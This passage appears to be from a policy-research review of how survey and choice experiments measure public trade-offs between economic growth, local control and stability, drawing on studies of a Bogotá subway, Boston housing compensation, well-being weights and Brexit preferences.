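Global Progress, a centre-left policy network, and the polling company YouGov came closer to asking about a trade-off in August and September 2022. They surveyed more than 14,000 people in 11 countries. One answer was that the government should do as much as it can for the economy as a whole, even if growth "favors those regions that are already well-off". The other was that it should concentrate on less well-off regions, even if that meant less growth overall. In all 11 countries, more people chose the second answer than the first. Center for American Progress Action's *What’s the Point?*, from the advocacy arm of a left-leaning American think tank, reports these results among others:

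| Country | Help poorer regions | Maximise growth | Undecided or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Spain | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| France | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Germany | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Sweden | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| United States | 33% | 23% | 44% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. In the United States, it is larger than either of them, so the American result is better evidence that many people had no view or disliked both answers than of a preference for regional balance.

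Ipsos reported in 2026 that nearly half of Britons favoured improving the economy nationally over regional development, in contrast to the seemingly decisive British result of 2022. Opinion may have changed in those four years, when living standards were a constant worry. The 2022 wording also probably helped the regional side, because it described growth as favouring places that are already well off, and many people who want a stronger national economy would hesitate to agree with that.

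The 2022 question didn't specify how much growth the country would lose, either. Someone might give up a tenth of a percentage point to help poorer regions but not two points. Pollsters can specify a loss, as YouGov did with Brexit (covered below). People who want the government to help poorer regions also don't necessarily want those regions to make their own decisions, since the central government could spend the money itself.

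Survey respondents can give a generous or respectable answer without having to act on it or pay for what they support. In the Greek survey, 92% said they always or usually vote, but official turnout in the national election of June 2023 was 53%. Bogotá's urban development agency found that over three quarters of residents strongly supported building a subway. Two thirds also thought the national government should pay for all of it, which Colombian law doesn't allow.

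### A subway in Bogotá

Holland's fixed-budget study of that subway is a better test, because supporting the subway left less money for other things. It also tests whether personal stakes explain support. Holland surveyed 900 people in August 2016, after the city had published a route with 27 stations but before construction began. A third lived within 500 metres of a planned station, a third between 500 metres and a kilometre away, and a third further out. Each third had the same mix of social classes, and everyone saw a map of the route.

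On average, people used enough of their budget to cast about 2.5 votes for the subway. Neither living near a station nor owning a home made a clear difference to that number. Among owners near a station, 67% expected their property to rise in value, compared with less than half of owners in the furthest zone. But owners who expected a rise were no more likely to support the subway than those who didn't.

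Beliefs about traffic mattered more. People who thought the subway would reduce congestion cast 0.9 more votes for it than people who expected no effect, whether or not they expected a shorter journey themselves. Those who took the survey just after the evening rush hour cast about a third of a vote more than those who took it at other times. The people at home before rush hour may have differed from those who had just got back, although the two groups looked similar. Upper-class residents cast about half a vote more than the poorest. There was no such class difference over highways, so upper-class residents weren't keener on building in general.

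Holland also told some respondents that people near the line would pay more towards it, or that districts further away would get new roads and public works. Neither change raised support for the line, even in the districts it was meant to help. The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects, but it provides no evidence that opposition comes mainly from people who would pay for a line they can't use.

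A subway may be unusual in this respect, because a driver on the other side of the city can benefit from emptier roads. A block of flats brings noise and traffic to its neighbours, while most of the people it helps don't live there yet.

### New housing in Boston and New Hampshire

In *How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation*, Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024) tested whether money can win over the neighbours of new housing. Nearly 600 Boston residents each marked their home on a map and then saw five imaginary proposals within about a mile of it. A photograph showed the existing building, and a blue block drawn over it showed the new one, twice as tall and with three times as many homes. In some proposals, tenants would pay market rents, while in others half of the homes would go to low-income tenants with housing vouchers.

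After giving a first opinion, respondents learned that the developer would pay for the neighbourhood's approval, and then said how they would vote. The offer was between $50 and $10,000 per resident, either in cash or as spending on parks and streets. These amounts were realistic, as Boston developers often negotiate with neighbours in this way. In agreements signed between 2016 and 2021 that put a figure on the benefits, the average was roughly $1,680 per nearby resident.

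On average, people voted for 49% of the proposals. Doubling the payment raised support for market-rate housing by 3.7 percentage points, which implies that going from the smallest offer to the largest would raise it by about 28 points. It made no difference whether the money came as cash or as public spending. But money had no detectable effect on support for buildings with low-income housing, which were 9 points more popular to begin with.

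Money did not work equally well for market-rate and low-income housing, which suggests that neighbours object to more than noise and traffic. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner suggest that low-income housing makes people think more about how they feel towards the poor and less about what they themselves will gain or lose. Consistent with this, people explaining their votes on market-rate buildings mentioned dollars almost twice as often as those explaining votes on low-income housing. The same person may therefore be willing to negotiate over a market-rate building but judge a low-income one by their values.

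Offering payment can even reduce support. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner cite a 1996 study by Bruno Frey and colleagues, in which people became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when offered a small sum for it. Frey and colleagues thought the money took away the satisfaction of doing a civic duty.

The Boston sample was unusual because most of the city is liberal and the researchers recruited some people through neighbourhood associations, to reach the sort of residents who attend planning meetings. The experiment also can't show how much people value local control, because the researchers told everyone to imagine that the neighbourhood would vote on the proposal. Residents had no way to show whether they would resent the same building if the state imposed it.

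*Framing Affordable Housing* (Matheis and Sorens, 2020) describes a survey in New Hampshire, where towns make most decisions about land use. Respondents chose between imaginary developments in their own neighbourhoods. Homeowners tended to object to the features that usually provoke local opposition, though not to all of them, while people who didn't own homes often welcomed those features. We would expect this difference if financial stakes affect people's views, since new building can lower house values, which hurts owners, and rents, which helps renters.

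But opinions on housing rules were also easy to influence. Matheis and Sorens showed some people a short message before asking whether their town should relax its rules. Messages about property rights and about fairness both increased support for building among voters of different parties and ideologies, although the researchers had expected the property rights message to work on conservatives and the fairness message on liberals. The messages changed opinions without changing who owned a house, so voters' stakes don't fully explain their views. It is less clear whether the effect would last through a public meeting where opponents also made their case.

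### A district's losses and a city's gains

*The Importance of Breaking Even* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2023) uses dollar amounts to study conflicts between local interests and those of the wider public. The researchers asked 500 Americans to imagine that their city council had approved a road project with their own councillor's support. They randomly varied the average person's gain or loss after taxes, from a $50 loss to a $50 gain, separately for the city and the respondent's district. Each respondent judged three such projects.

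When the city as a whole gained, people's approval of their councillor depended heavily on whether their district lost any money. On a scale from −1 to 1, approval rose by 0.37 when the district went from losing $1 per person to breaking even. Going from $0 to a gain of $25 added only 0.05, which could have been chance. A weighted sum of the city's and district's gains, like the objective function used earlier, would not produce the jump at break-even, because in that formula each extra dollar for the district adds the same amount.

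But people also cared about the rest of the city. If the project lost money overall, they gave a councillor little credit for making sure the district broke even.

Gerber and colleagues used these results to estimate what would happen if winning districts compensated losing ones. In their example, a project makes four districts $4 per person better off and six districts $1 worse off:

| | Return in the four winning districts | Councillor's support there | Return in the other six | Councillor's support there |
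|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $4.00 | 65.8% | −$1.00 | 32.8% |
| Losses fully repaid | $2.50 | 65.6% | $0.00 | 57.2% |

Repaying the losses costs councillors in the winning districts almost nothing and makes the project safe for the other six to support. This supports the idea, discussed above, of paying likely losers before a vote. It may also help explain why compensation in Boston worked only gradually. Nobody there could say what a taller building next door would cost them in dollars, so they had no clear break-even point.

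The jump appeared again in two further experiments, though the effects were smaller in the first. The second used new water pipes instead of a road, and a county or state instead of a city. People outside a district have much less reason to care about its water pipes than about its roads.

People may have been reacting to the word "loses" or to a minus sign, since almost nobody would care about a real difference of $1. But being on the losing side may matter in itself, because it suggests that other people are taking advantage of you. Another experiment by Gerber and colleagues supports this. In it, the councillor's challenger complained that the district paid in as much as others while some other district got a lot more. That complaint could reduce the councillor's support by as much as breaking even had raised it, even though the district had lost nothing.

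## Choice experiments: how people weigh the parts of a good life

Surveys can show that people want both higher incomes and more say over what happens to them, but they rarely show how much of one people would give up for the other. The economist Daniel Benjamin and several co-authors have tried to measure this by asking Americans to choose repeatedly between small improvements to different parts of their lives. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call these parts "aspects" of well-being. Respondents rated aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose, for instance, between a few more points for their family's happiness and a few more for their cultures and traditions being honoured, with everything else staying the same.

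### From choices to weights

The method assumes that a person picks the option with the larger product:

marginal utility of the aspect × size of the change

Suppose one more point of financial security is worth 3 to someone and one more point of control over her life is worth 2. If she is offered 3 points of security or 4 of control, she compares 9 with 8 and chooses security. If the offer of control rises to 5 points, she compares 9 with 10 and chooses control. A researcher who sees only these two choices can work out that a point of security is worth between 1.33 and 1.67 times as much to her as a point of control, and further choices narrow that range.

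Real people are less consistent than this, especially when two options are nearly as good as each other. The statistical model therefore adds some random error to every choice:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ[ln((M_A × Δ_A) ÷ (M_B × Δ_B)) ÷ σ]

M is the marginal utility of an aspect, Δ is the size of the change and σ measures how erratic the person's choices are. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and larger numbers into higher probabilities. If σ is 0.5, the woman in the example chooses security 59% of the time when the products are 9 and 8, and 95% of the time when they are 9 and 4.

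A computer then searches for the marginal utilities, or weights, that best fit everyone's answers. The model gives each person their own weights but treats them as clustered around an average, so other people's answers can help fill gaps in one person's. Only the ratios between weights are meaningful, so the weights are scaled to average 1 across aspects.

### Choosing for oneself and voting for the country

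Benjamin and colleagues had used a simpler version of this method in December 2011, for *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They listed 136 aspects, mostly from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. About 4,600 Americans then chose between options that differed on two to six aspects, with each difference described as slight, moderate or large. Of the choices that the study analyses, 11 were framed as personal decisions and another five as nationwide votes on a national policy that would affect everybody.

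The study gives each aspect a score for how far it moved people's choices. A score of 0.46, the highest for any aspect of personal life, means that switching a large advantage on that aspect from one option to the other moved the average answer by 46% of the scale. These aspects come closest to growth, local control and stability:

| Objective | Aspect | Own life | National vote |
|---|---|---|---|
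| Growth | GDP growth | – | 0.18 |
| | Average income (GDP per head) | – | 0.17 |
| | Low unemployment | – | 0.24 |
| | Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Control | Free speech and taking part in politics and community life | – | 0.29 |
| | Sense of control over one's life | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Stability | Order and stability in society | – | 0.18 |
| | Order and stability in one's life | 0.24 | 0.18 |
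| | Sense of security about the future | 0.33 | 0.26 |

In the national votes, people gave free speech and participation more weight than GDP growth, by about three times the standard error of the difference. They gave growth and social order the same weight. But respondents had to assume that the options were equal in every way the question didn't mention. Taken literally, a vote for faster growth was a vote for growth that created no extra jobs and made nobody's finances more secure. The low score for growth is therefore compatible with growth mattering because of its effects, such as jobs and financial security. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013), in *Web Appendix to “Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction”*, explain that they included GDP as a familiar proxy for well-being, not as something people fundamentally want.

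None of the aspects in the table quite matches local control or stability as defined here. People can have excellent opportunities to take part in politics even if the central government decides everything, and an orderly society can change quickly.

Most scores were lower in the votes than in the personal choices, so ranks are easier to compare. Among the 108 aspects that appeared in both, having many options and the freedom to choose among them rose from 9th in the personal choices to 1st in the votes. Freedom from being lied to or betrayed rose from 23rd to 5th, being treated with dignity from 26th to 11th, and freedom from emotional abuse from 68th to 16th. A sense of community and belonging rose from 87th to 30th, while life satisfaction fell from 11th to 53rd. Security was important in both settings but ranked slightly lower in the votes, with financial security going from 6th to 8th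 and physical safety from 21st to 22nd. The highest score in the votes, 0.39, went to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which was not among the personal choices.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people voting on policy would rather give other people more choices than choose outcomes for them. If so, some voters may support local control even for towns where they don't live.

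Liberals and conservatives agreed much more about their own lives than about the country. For personal choices, any two groups' scores had a correlation of at least 0.86, whether the groups differed by sex, age, income, religion or ideology. For national votes, the correlation between liberals and conservatives fell to 0.60. Part of this drop is noise, because each person cast only five votes and the study split people into three ideological groups. But some differences in ranking were very large. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked 1st among liberals and 113th among conservatives, while people's ability to have and raise children ranked 111th among liberals and 8th among conservatives.

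### Family, money and health

The 2011 survey asked each person too few questions to estimate individual weights, so its main results treat all respondents as having the same weights. *What Do People Want?* used a much longer survey. Between June and December 2022, 3,358 people who passed the quality checks made over a million choices. They came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The main analysis covers 126 aspects and the 896 people who completed enough of the follow-up surveys to make choices about every aspect. Each of them made about 640 choices.

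To summarise the results, Benjamin and colleagues had software sort the aspects into clusters by the meaning of their wording. Some typical weights, relative to the average aspect, were:

| Aspect or cluster | Weight |
|---|---|
| Your children's health (parents only) | 67 |
| Family health and well-being | 4.2 |
| Love and relationships | 3.6 |
| Financial security | 2.7 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | about 2 |
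| Sleep | 1.0 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

People's own physical and mental health ranked just below financial security when the researchers grouped the aspects by hand. Life satisfaction had only a modest weight, and people would give up a point of it to gain much less than a point of several other aspects. This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to use life satisfaction as the main measure of welfare.

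Financial security is the closest of these to growth, because the researchers deliberately asked about ends rather than means such as income. For control and stability, the survey included a sense of control over one's life, ordinary citizens' ability to influence the national government, and not having to worry about unemployment. Again, no item covered which level of government should decide or how fast a place should change. In conference slides, Benjamin and colleagues reported that local public goods, such as clean air in one's own area, ranked well above national and global ones, which came last of 15 groups. This suggests people care more about conditions nearby, but they could want clean air without minding who provides it.

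The survey's instructions are another explanation for the low weights on public goods. *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them. When a choice involved the community, the nation or the world, respondents were told to think only of themselves and their loved ones. They were asked to imagine moving to one of two copies of Earth, both of which would go on existing whichever they chose. A respondent following these instructions would give no weight to the benefits of a just society for strangers. Voters have no such instructions, and several public goods had some of the highest scores in the 2011 survey's national votes, so the 2022 weights are a poor guide to how people would vote, though a reasonable guide to what they want for their families.

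### Differences within groups and between them

Benjamin and colleagues found that people's weights differ far more within demographic groups than between them. Weights varied widely even for happiness, life satisfaction and similar measures, which were among the aspects people agreed about most. For these, someone one standard deviation above the typical weight valued a point 3.4 to 6.7 times as much as someone one standard deviation below.

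Weights differed little between groups. Women put more weight than men on not feeling anxious, the only clear difference between the sexes. Older people put more weight on physical health, and Black respondents put more on not suffering discrimination. Democrats cared more about women being treated fairly, while Republicans and religious people cared more about their culture and traditions being honoured. The largest differences were between parents and non-parents, mainly over children and family. There were no clear differences by education and no systematic ones by income.

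A group average can be a poor guide to what individuals value, as an invented example shows. Suppose older people typically put a weight of 1.2 on control over their lives and younger people put 1.0. Within each age group, someone one standard deviation above the typical weight has 2.5 times that weight. In a randomly chosen pair of one older and one younger person, the younger one will care more about control 44% of the time. It would be accurate to report that older people typically value control 20% more, but age explains only about 1% of the variation.

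The study may somewhat understate differences between groups because its model pulls each person's estimated weights towards the overall average. With 896 people, it could also detect only fairly large differences. It doesn't report comparisons between regions, or between cities and the countryside, which would be more relevant to local control. If weights vary as much within regions as they do within age groups, Oates's case for regional decisions is weaker than it looks.

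The finding also concerns people's own lives, and in the 2011 survey ideology made a much bigger difference when people voted on national policy. Two voters who want much the same for their own families may still disagree about what the government should do for other families.

### Taste and circumstance

Benjamin and colleagues use the terms supply and demand to separate differences in circumstances from differences in taste. A person's supply of an aspect of a good life depends on how much money, time and effort it takes them to get more of it. Their demand is how much they would want it if it were equally hard for everyone to get.

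Suppose people have the same tastes, but some live in towns where the council listens and others in towns where it doesn't. Those with unresponsive councils will have less influence, so they will place a higher value on gaining a little more. If people differ in their circumstances rather than their tastes, those with less of an aspect should put more weight on it.

Now suppose everyone lives in the same town, but some residents care more about having influence than others. Influence gets harder to gain as people acquire more of it, so the next point takes one hour a week for a resident with little influence and four for a resident with a lot. A keen resident keeps going to meetings until another point is no longer worth four hours, while a less keen one stops when it is no longer worth one. The keen resident ends up with more influence and still values the next point more. If people differ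 in their tastes, then those with a high level of something should also give it a high weight.

In the 2022 data, weights fell as levels rose for many aspects, including many related to health and money, which suggests that circumstances help explain why people's weights differ. For other aspects, weights stayed flat or rose. As a check, the researchers asked 364 people whether those who don't care much about getting more of an aspect feel that way because they already have plenty or because they don't value it. Weights tended to fall more steeply for aspects where people thought having plenty was the main reason. The correlation was 0.41, so people's intuitions supported the theory but left most of the variation between aspects unexplained.

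This matters for any claim that two groups have different objectives. Suppose everyone has the same objective function, in which the marginal utility of an aspect is 1 divided by its current level. One person has 20 points of financial security and 80 of control over her life, so a point of security is worth four times as much to her as a point of control. Another has 80 points of security and 20 of control, so the reverse is true for him. She would support a policy that added 5 points of security and took away 5 of control, and he would oppose it. A pollster might call her a growth-first voter and him a control-first voter, although their votes differ only because their circumstances do.

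Several of the group differences in the study seem to arise because people care more about what they have less of. Health gets worse with age, and Benjamin and colleagues think the weight Black respondents put on avoiding discrimination probably reflects their experience of it. Political differences are harder to explain this way. Liberals and conservatives share the same global environment, so having less of it can't explain why liberals care more about it, though they may believe it is in a worse state.

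Income made no systematic difference to the weights, although poorer people should put more weight on money if circumstances matter. One possible reason is that the weights are relative. Someone who is short of money is often also in worse health and under more stress. If money, health and relief from stress all become more valuable to them together, the ratios between the weights need not change. Income may also be a poorer guide to how short of money people feel than their own ratings of their financial security.

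These patterns come from comparing different people at one time, so they don't prove that giving someone more security would reduce the weight that person puts on it. Testing that would require following the same people as their lives changed.

### How far to trust the weights

The sample is a weakness, at least for estimating a whole country's weights. The 2022 respondents were more likely than other Americans to have a degree and to be under 50, and less likely to be Black, Hispanic or well-off. The 896 in the main analysis had also kept returning for surveys that paid $1.50 for 12 to 15 minutes' work, and people willing to do that may well put an unusual weight on money. *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships* (Lomas, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding in its title for 22 countries, with religion or spirituality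 and money ranked below those five. This agrees with the American results on health and relationships but not on money.

The choices were also hypothetical. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which people overstated how much they would pay for a beef steak, but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. That is reassuring, because the well-being surveys also measure trade-offs rather than totals, though most people would probably find 4 more points of control over their lives harder to imagine than a better steak.

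The results didn't depend much on the format of the question. When the researchers asked how important each aspect was, the average answers correlated at 0.84 with the logarithms of the weights. The correlation was 0.93 when they asked how much people would give up for more of the aspect. Because importance ratings track the logarithms, a modest difference in rating can correspond to a large difference in weight. An aspect rated one standard deviation more important had about 4.4 times the weight. This may partly explain why it is hard to tell what people would sacrifice from polls in which they rate nearly every goal as important.

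People may also give answers that make them look good. The researchers asked whether someone might understate how much they wanted each aspect because admitting it would look bad. The answers explained 15% of the variation in average (log) weights across aspects, which implies that the least embarrassing aspects had about 15 times the weight of the most embarrassing, such as earning more than the people around you. Removing this pattern hardly changed the ranking of aspects (the rank correlation before and after was 0.94). The correction probably removes too much, since parents don't care about their children's health merely to look good. In a revised version, Benjamin and colleagues therefore give a range for each weight, from taking answers at face value to overcorrecting for this bias.

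The results for status are the most suspect. In the 2011 survey, higher social status and more power over other people had slightly negative scores, as if people preferred less of them. Yet Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues found in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* that status helped explain which options people chose, even after accounting for how happy they expected to be. The same study found this for control over one's life, which suggests that people want control for reasons besides happiness. People who want local control in order to keep newcomers out may similarly understate how much they care about it.

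One point of health may not be the same size as one point of trust. Benjamin and colleagues tried replacing points with standard deviations, so that each change moved a person equally far up the range of other people's ratings. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.992. People also use rating scales differently, and Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues found in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that these differences are related to demographics. If someone's points are twice as large as other people's on every aspect, the ratios between that person's weights stay the same. But if their points are larger on some aspects than on others, this will wrongly appear in the model as a difference in what they want, so some of the variation within groups may come from how people use the scale.

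Even if the weights are accurate, which aspects should decide a policy also depends on how much the policy changes each one. For example, if the 2022 weights stayed constant over such a large change, people would value 15 more points of social trust more than 1 more point of financial security.

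## Choice experiments: what British voters would give up for control

Britain's departure from the European Union is probably the best-measured case of a population weighing income against control. Membership gave British firms easy access to a large market, but it bound the country to many shared rules and let EU citizens live and work there. After a narrow majority voted to leave in June 2016, politicians argued for years about the terms, and researchers repeatedly asked voters what they would give up to get the terms they wanted. Leaving would move powers from Brussels to London, so the control at stake was national, and many voters would not have called it local.

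### A price worth paying

In 2017, YouGov asked Leave voters whether "significant damage to the British economy" would be a price worth paying for Brexit, and then whether losing their own job or a relative's would be. Remain voters answered matching questions about staying in:

| | Leave voters, to leave | Remain voters, to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage is worth it | 61% | 34% |
| Economic damage is not worth it | 20% | 38% |
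| A job loss in the family is worth it | 39% | 18% |
| A job loss in the family is not worth it | 38% | 61% |

Both groups were much less willing to accept a loss that would affect them personally. The gap between the groups is harder to interpret, because Leave voters who expected Brexit to make the country richer could accept damage that they never thought would happen, and "significant damage" could mean anything from a bad year to a depression.

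How much voters personally had to lose probably explains part of the pattern too. The share of Leave voters who would accept a job loss rose from 25% among 18–24-year-olds to 50% among those aged 65 and over, many of whom had no job to lose. But older Leave voters were also more willing to accept damage to the national economy (71%, against 46% of the youngest).

Later events provide a rough check on the 61%. By autumn 2024, according to UK in Changing Europe's *Ten Years On* (2026), 47% of Leave voters thought Brexit had made the country economically worse off. Only 40% of them said they would still vote to stay out. Many Leave voters who thought Brexit had harmed the economy therefore no longer seemed to think it was worthwhile. But these voters may have been less committed to begin with, and many didn't get what they had hoped for. Kellner (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*,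 reports that in 2017, 57% of Leave voters expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall. By 2024, most Leave voters felt that those hopes had not been met.

### Control in pounds per week

A choice experiment can put a size on the trade-off that YouGov's question left vague. Rohr, Pollitt and colleagues (2017), in *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?*, worked at King's College London, the research institute RAND Europe and the University of Cambridge. In February and March 2017 they surveyed 917 people from a random sample of the British population, which is better than the volunteer panels most online polls use. Respondents chose between possible relationships with the EU that varied in seven ways:

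- freedom to travel for holidays
- freedom to live and work abroad
- Britain's contribution to the EU budget
- whether Britain could make its own trade deals with other countries
- trade in services with the EU
- trade in goods with the EU
- how many of its own laws Britain made

Most restrictions applied in both directions. If EU citizens needed a permit to work in Britain, for example, Britons needed one to work in the EU.

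The budget contribution, which the survey also expressed as an amount per household per week, lets the researchers convert the other features into money:

value of a feature = effect of the feature on choices ÷ effect of an extra £1 a week on choices

The main average values were:

| Comparison | Value per household per week |
|---|---|
| Trading goods freely with the EU, rather than at high extra cost | £17 |
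| Trading goods freely with the EU, rather than at some extra cost | £6 |
| Being able to provide services in the EU | £12 |
| Britain making its own trade deals | £12 |
| EU membership, rather than leaving with no deal | £14 |
| A deal like Norway's, rather than EU membership | £14 |

Norway belongs to the single market, so it trades with the EU largely under common rules, but it is outside the customs union and can make its own trade deals. On average, people also wanted Britain to make all its own laws, but they valued this less than either access to the single market or the power to make trade deals.

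Rohr and colleagues warn that the absolute values are accurate only to an order of magnitude. One reason is that respondents were "relatively insensitive" to the size of the budget contribution (Lu, Rohr and colleagues, 2018, in a technical addendum to the follow-up study, also titled *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?*). For example, if free trade in goods adds 0.34 to a deal's appeal and each extra pound takes away 0.02, free trade is worth £17. If people would mind each pound twice as much when the bill arrived, free trade would be worth only £8.50, and every other value would also halve. The ratios between the values would not change, so the finding that people valued frictionless goods trade somewhat more than independent trade deals is safer than any particular sum for either.

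The estimate of £14 a week for avoiding no deal also depends heavily on holiday travel, because the no-deal option included visas. People valued visa-free holiday travel more than anything else in the study, at £17 a week or more. Without the visa requirement, no deal would have scored a few pounds above EU membership. British tourists have not needed visas for short trips to the EU since Brexit. So although the result is good evidence that people disliked the package described to them, it only weakly supports the claim that they would have paid £14 a week to avoid trading without a deal.

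A critic objected that holidays had hardly featured in the referendum campaign and didn't belong in the experiment. The researchers replied that they were trying to anticipate which issues would become important, and that travel later did. They were right to ask about travel, but anyone using the total to measure how voters trade off income against control should exclude travel first.

### Opposite views on making laws

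On average, voters placed a modest value on making all laws at home, but their views differed by education. People without degrees wanted Britain to make all its own laws and disliked being subject to EU law, while people with degrees, about a quarter of the sample, preferred that EU law continue to apply in areas such as employment and the environment.

Averaging opposite preferences can make a population look almost indifferent. Suppose three quarters of households would pay £5 a week to end EU law and the other quarter would pay £9 to keep it. The average household would then pay £1.50 to end it, although every household has a much stronger preference than that. A government that relied on the average would conclude that it could safely trade this issue away.

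Rohr and colleagues also report that people with degrees held stronger views. For instance, they would pay over £40 a week to avoid needing a visa and health insurance for holidays. But they were also less sensitive to the budget contribution, perhaps because they had higher incomes. Each value is calculated by dividing by this sensitivity, so a lower sensitivity makes every value larger. Some of the apparent strength of feeling may therefore only show that a pound mattered less to them. This can't explain the split over laws, because a lower sensitivity changes the size of a value but not its sign.

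Why education divided people in this way is less clear. Of the other characteristics the researchers tested, including age, sex, income, occupation and region, only country of birth had a clear effect, and only on views about living and working abroad. If the split were mainly about money, we would expect income to matter too, though a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect. Graduates may also be more likely to have jobs that depend on ties with Europe, or to expect different results from EU laws.

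The value voters put on independent trade deals is also an imperfect measure of how much they wanted control. Graduates valued these deals highly but preferred that Britain not make all its own laws. They probably saw trade deals mostly as a way to make the country richer, so the £12 partly measures demand for growth.

### The most popular compromise

In April and May 2018, Grant, Rohr and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment for a second report, *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?* They surveyed 916 people, including 752 from the first round. After a year of argument about Brexit, the average values had barely changed. The only clear difference was that people cared slightly less about requiring work permits.

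In both years, respondents also chose between four complete packages. The researchers described the terms of each but left out names such as "Norway" or "no deal", which had become political slogans. The Norway-like package is membership of the European Economic Area (EEA):

| Package chosen | All, 2017 | All, 2018 | Leave voters, 2018 | Remain voters, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in the EU | 22% | 25% | 12% | 41% |
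| EEA | 38% | 43% | 34% | 47% |
| Customs union only | 14% | 11% | 16% | 6% |
| No deal | 27% | 22% | 39% | 6% |

Individuals were much less consistent than these totals suggest. Only half of those who answered in both years chose the same package both times. Almost a third moved to a closer relationship with the EU and a fifth to a more distant one. Some had presumably changed their minds, but others may have had no firm view in either year.

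The choices also give some idea of whether a majority cycle existed. Grant and colleagues used their estimates to simulate referendums between two options, assuming people would vote only on how they valued the terms. The EEA beat Remain, and Remain beat both the customs union and no deal. A cycle would require the customs union or no deal to beat the EEA. That is very unlikely, since 43% of people chose the EEA as their favourite and most of the 25% who chose Remain would surely prefer the EEA to a more distant relationship. The EEA was therefore probably the Condorcet winner among these four options.

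No major party supported the winning option at the time. Without it, Remain wins, because Remain beat both of the other options in the simulation. A country could therefore have had a majority for leaving on one set of terms, but also a majority for staying rather than leaving on either of two others, without any cycle in majority preferences.

In practice, the argument soon narrowed to a choice between remaining, the government's deal and no deal. The experiment doesn't show how voters would have ranked those three. When Grant and colleagues tried to value the government's proposals of July 2018, the result depended on how they interpreted the proposals. People would have liked them more than the EEA on one very optimistic reading, but much less than the customs union if the optimistic conditions were not met. Any ranking that included the deal would have reflected voters' guesses about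 its contents as well as their preferences.

The EEA may also have been popular partly because none of the experiment's seven features covered Britain's influence over EU decisions. EEA members must follow single market rules without a vote on them, which could be the package's worst drawback for someone who cares about control.

### Paying for lower immigration

For many Leave voters, control meant control over immigration. In *Pricing Immigration*, Hix, Kaufmann and Leeper (2020) tested how much income people would give up for it. In spring 2017 they asked 3,636 people in a YouGov panel to choose a level of net migration (arrivals minus departures). Net migration was then 330,000 a year, half of it from the EU. Respondents set one slider for EU migration and another for non-EU migration, each running from zero to the current level.

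With no mention of cost, the average person wanted about 133,000 migrants a year, or 40% of the current level. The researchers then asked everyone to choose again, after assigning them at random to one of four costs of cutting migration to zero:

- 5% of GDP
- 10% of GDP
- 5% of personal income
- 10% of personal income

Smaller cuts would cost less. Political scientists call concern about costs to the country sociotropic and concern about costs to oneself egocentric. Earlier research had suggested that sociotropic concerns shape views on immigration more than egocentric ones do.

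People accepted about 28,000 more migrants a year than before when faced with a cost of 5% of GDP. A cost of 5% of personal income had much the same effect. Doubling the loss of GDP made no clear difference, but doubling the loss of personal income raised the number of migrants people accepted by about another 11,000. In this experiment, personal costs mattered at least as much as national ones. People may find a tenth of their income easier to picture than a tenth of GDP, a term many British voters do not understand.

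Leave and Remain voters began from very different positions:

| | Leave voters | Remain voters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred net migration, no cost mentioned | 81,000 | 195,000 |
| Increase at a cost of 5% of GDP | 28,000 | 24,000 |
| Further increase at a cost of 10% of personal income | 5,000 (not significant) | 22,000 |

At the highest personal cost, Leave voters still wanted to cut migration by about 65% on average. If the cost rises in proportion to the cut, they were choosing to lose about 6.5% of their income on each slider, compared with about 2.7% for Remain voters. Both are large sums, but respondents didn't actually have to pay them.

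The abstract says that Leave voters responded less to cost than Remain voters, while the text says that the two groups' responses "appear to be similar". The extra response to a 10% personal loss was significant only among Remain voters, but this doesn't show that the groups differed from each other. The gap between their responses is about 17,000 migrants, with a standard error of nearly 10,000, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. The groups clearly differed in how much migration they wanted, but it is uncertain whether they also differed in how strongly they responded to cost.

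Hearing about a cost may also not explain all of the first increase, of about 28,000, because everyone faced some cost the second time and no group answered the question again without one. Most of the movement came from people who had first chosen levels close to zero. They had little room to move down, so some might have moved up even without hearing about a cost. The comparisons between the four costs don't have this problem, because people were randomly assigned to them.

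Unlike most polls, the experiment showed respondents the expected cost. Many said afterwards that they didn't know whether the figure was right, but most of those with an opinion thought the true cost would be at least as high. Doubt about the cost therefore can't easily explain why Leave voters still wanted such large cuts. Their reasons could have been control over who enters the country, a wish for their surroundings to change more slowly, or hostility to immigrants, and the slider responses don't distinguish between these.

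### Comparing whole deals

In *Policy Preferences and Policy Legitimacy After Referendums*, Hobolt, Tilley and Leeper (2020) studied immigration as one part of a complete deal. In April 2017 they showed 3,293 people five pairs of possible Brexit outcomes. Each outcome covered eight issues, including immigration controls, the powers of EU courts, the rights of EU citizens already in Britain, trade terms and payments to the EU.

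Leave and Remain voters differed little over trade, even though the Remain campaign had concentrated on the economic risks of leaving. Both preferred fewer barriers, and Remain voters cared only slightly more. The largest differences were over immigration, legal independence and the rights of EU citizens. Remain voters chose 60% of the outcomes in which all EU citizens could stay and 30% of those in which they all had to leave, while Leave voters chose 43% and 42%. Even Remain voters preferred more legal independence than EU membership allowed, so they weren't simply attached to existing arrangements.

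Hobolt and colleagues described trade policies but not their effects on incomes, to avoid pushing people towards economists' views. The experiment therefore measured values and beliefs together. Someone may have given trade barriers little weight because she cared more about sovereignty, or because she thought the barriers would do no harm.

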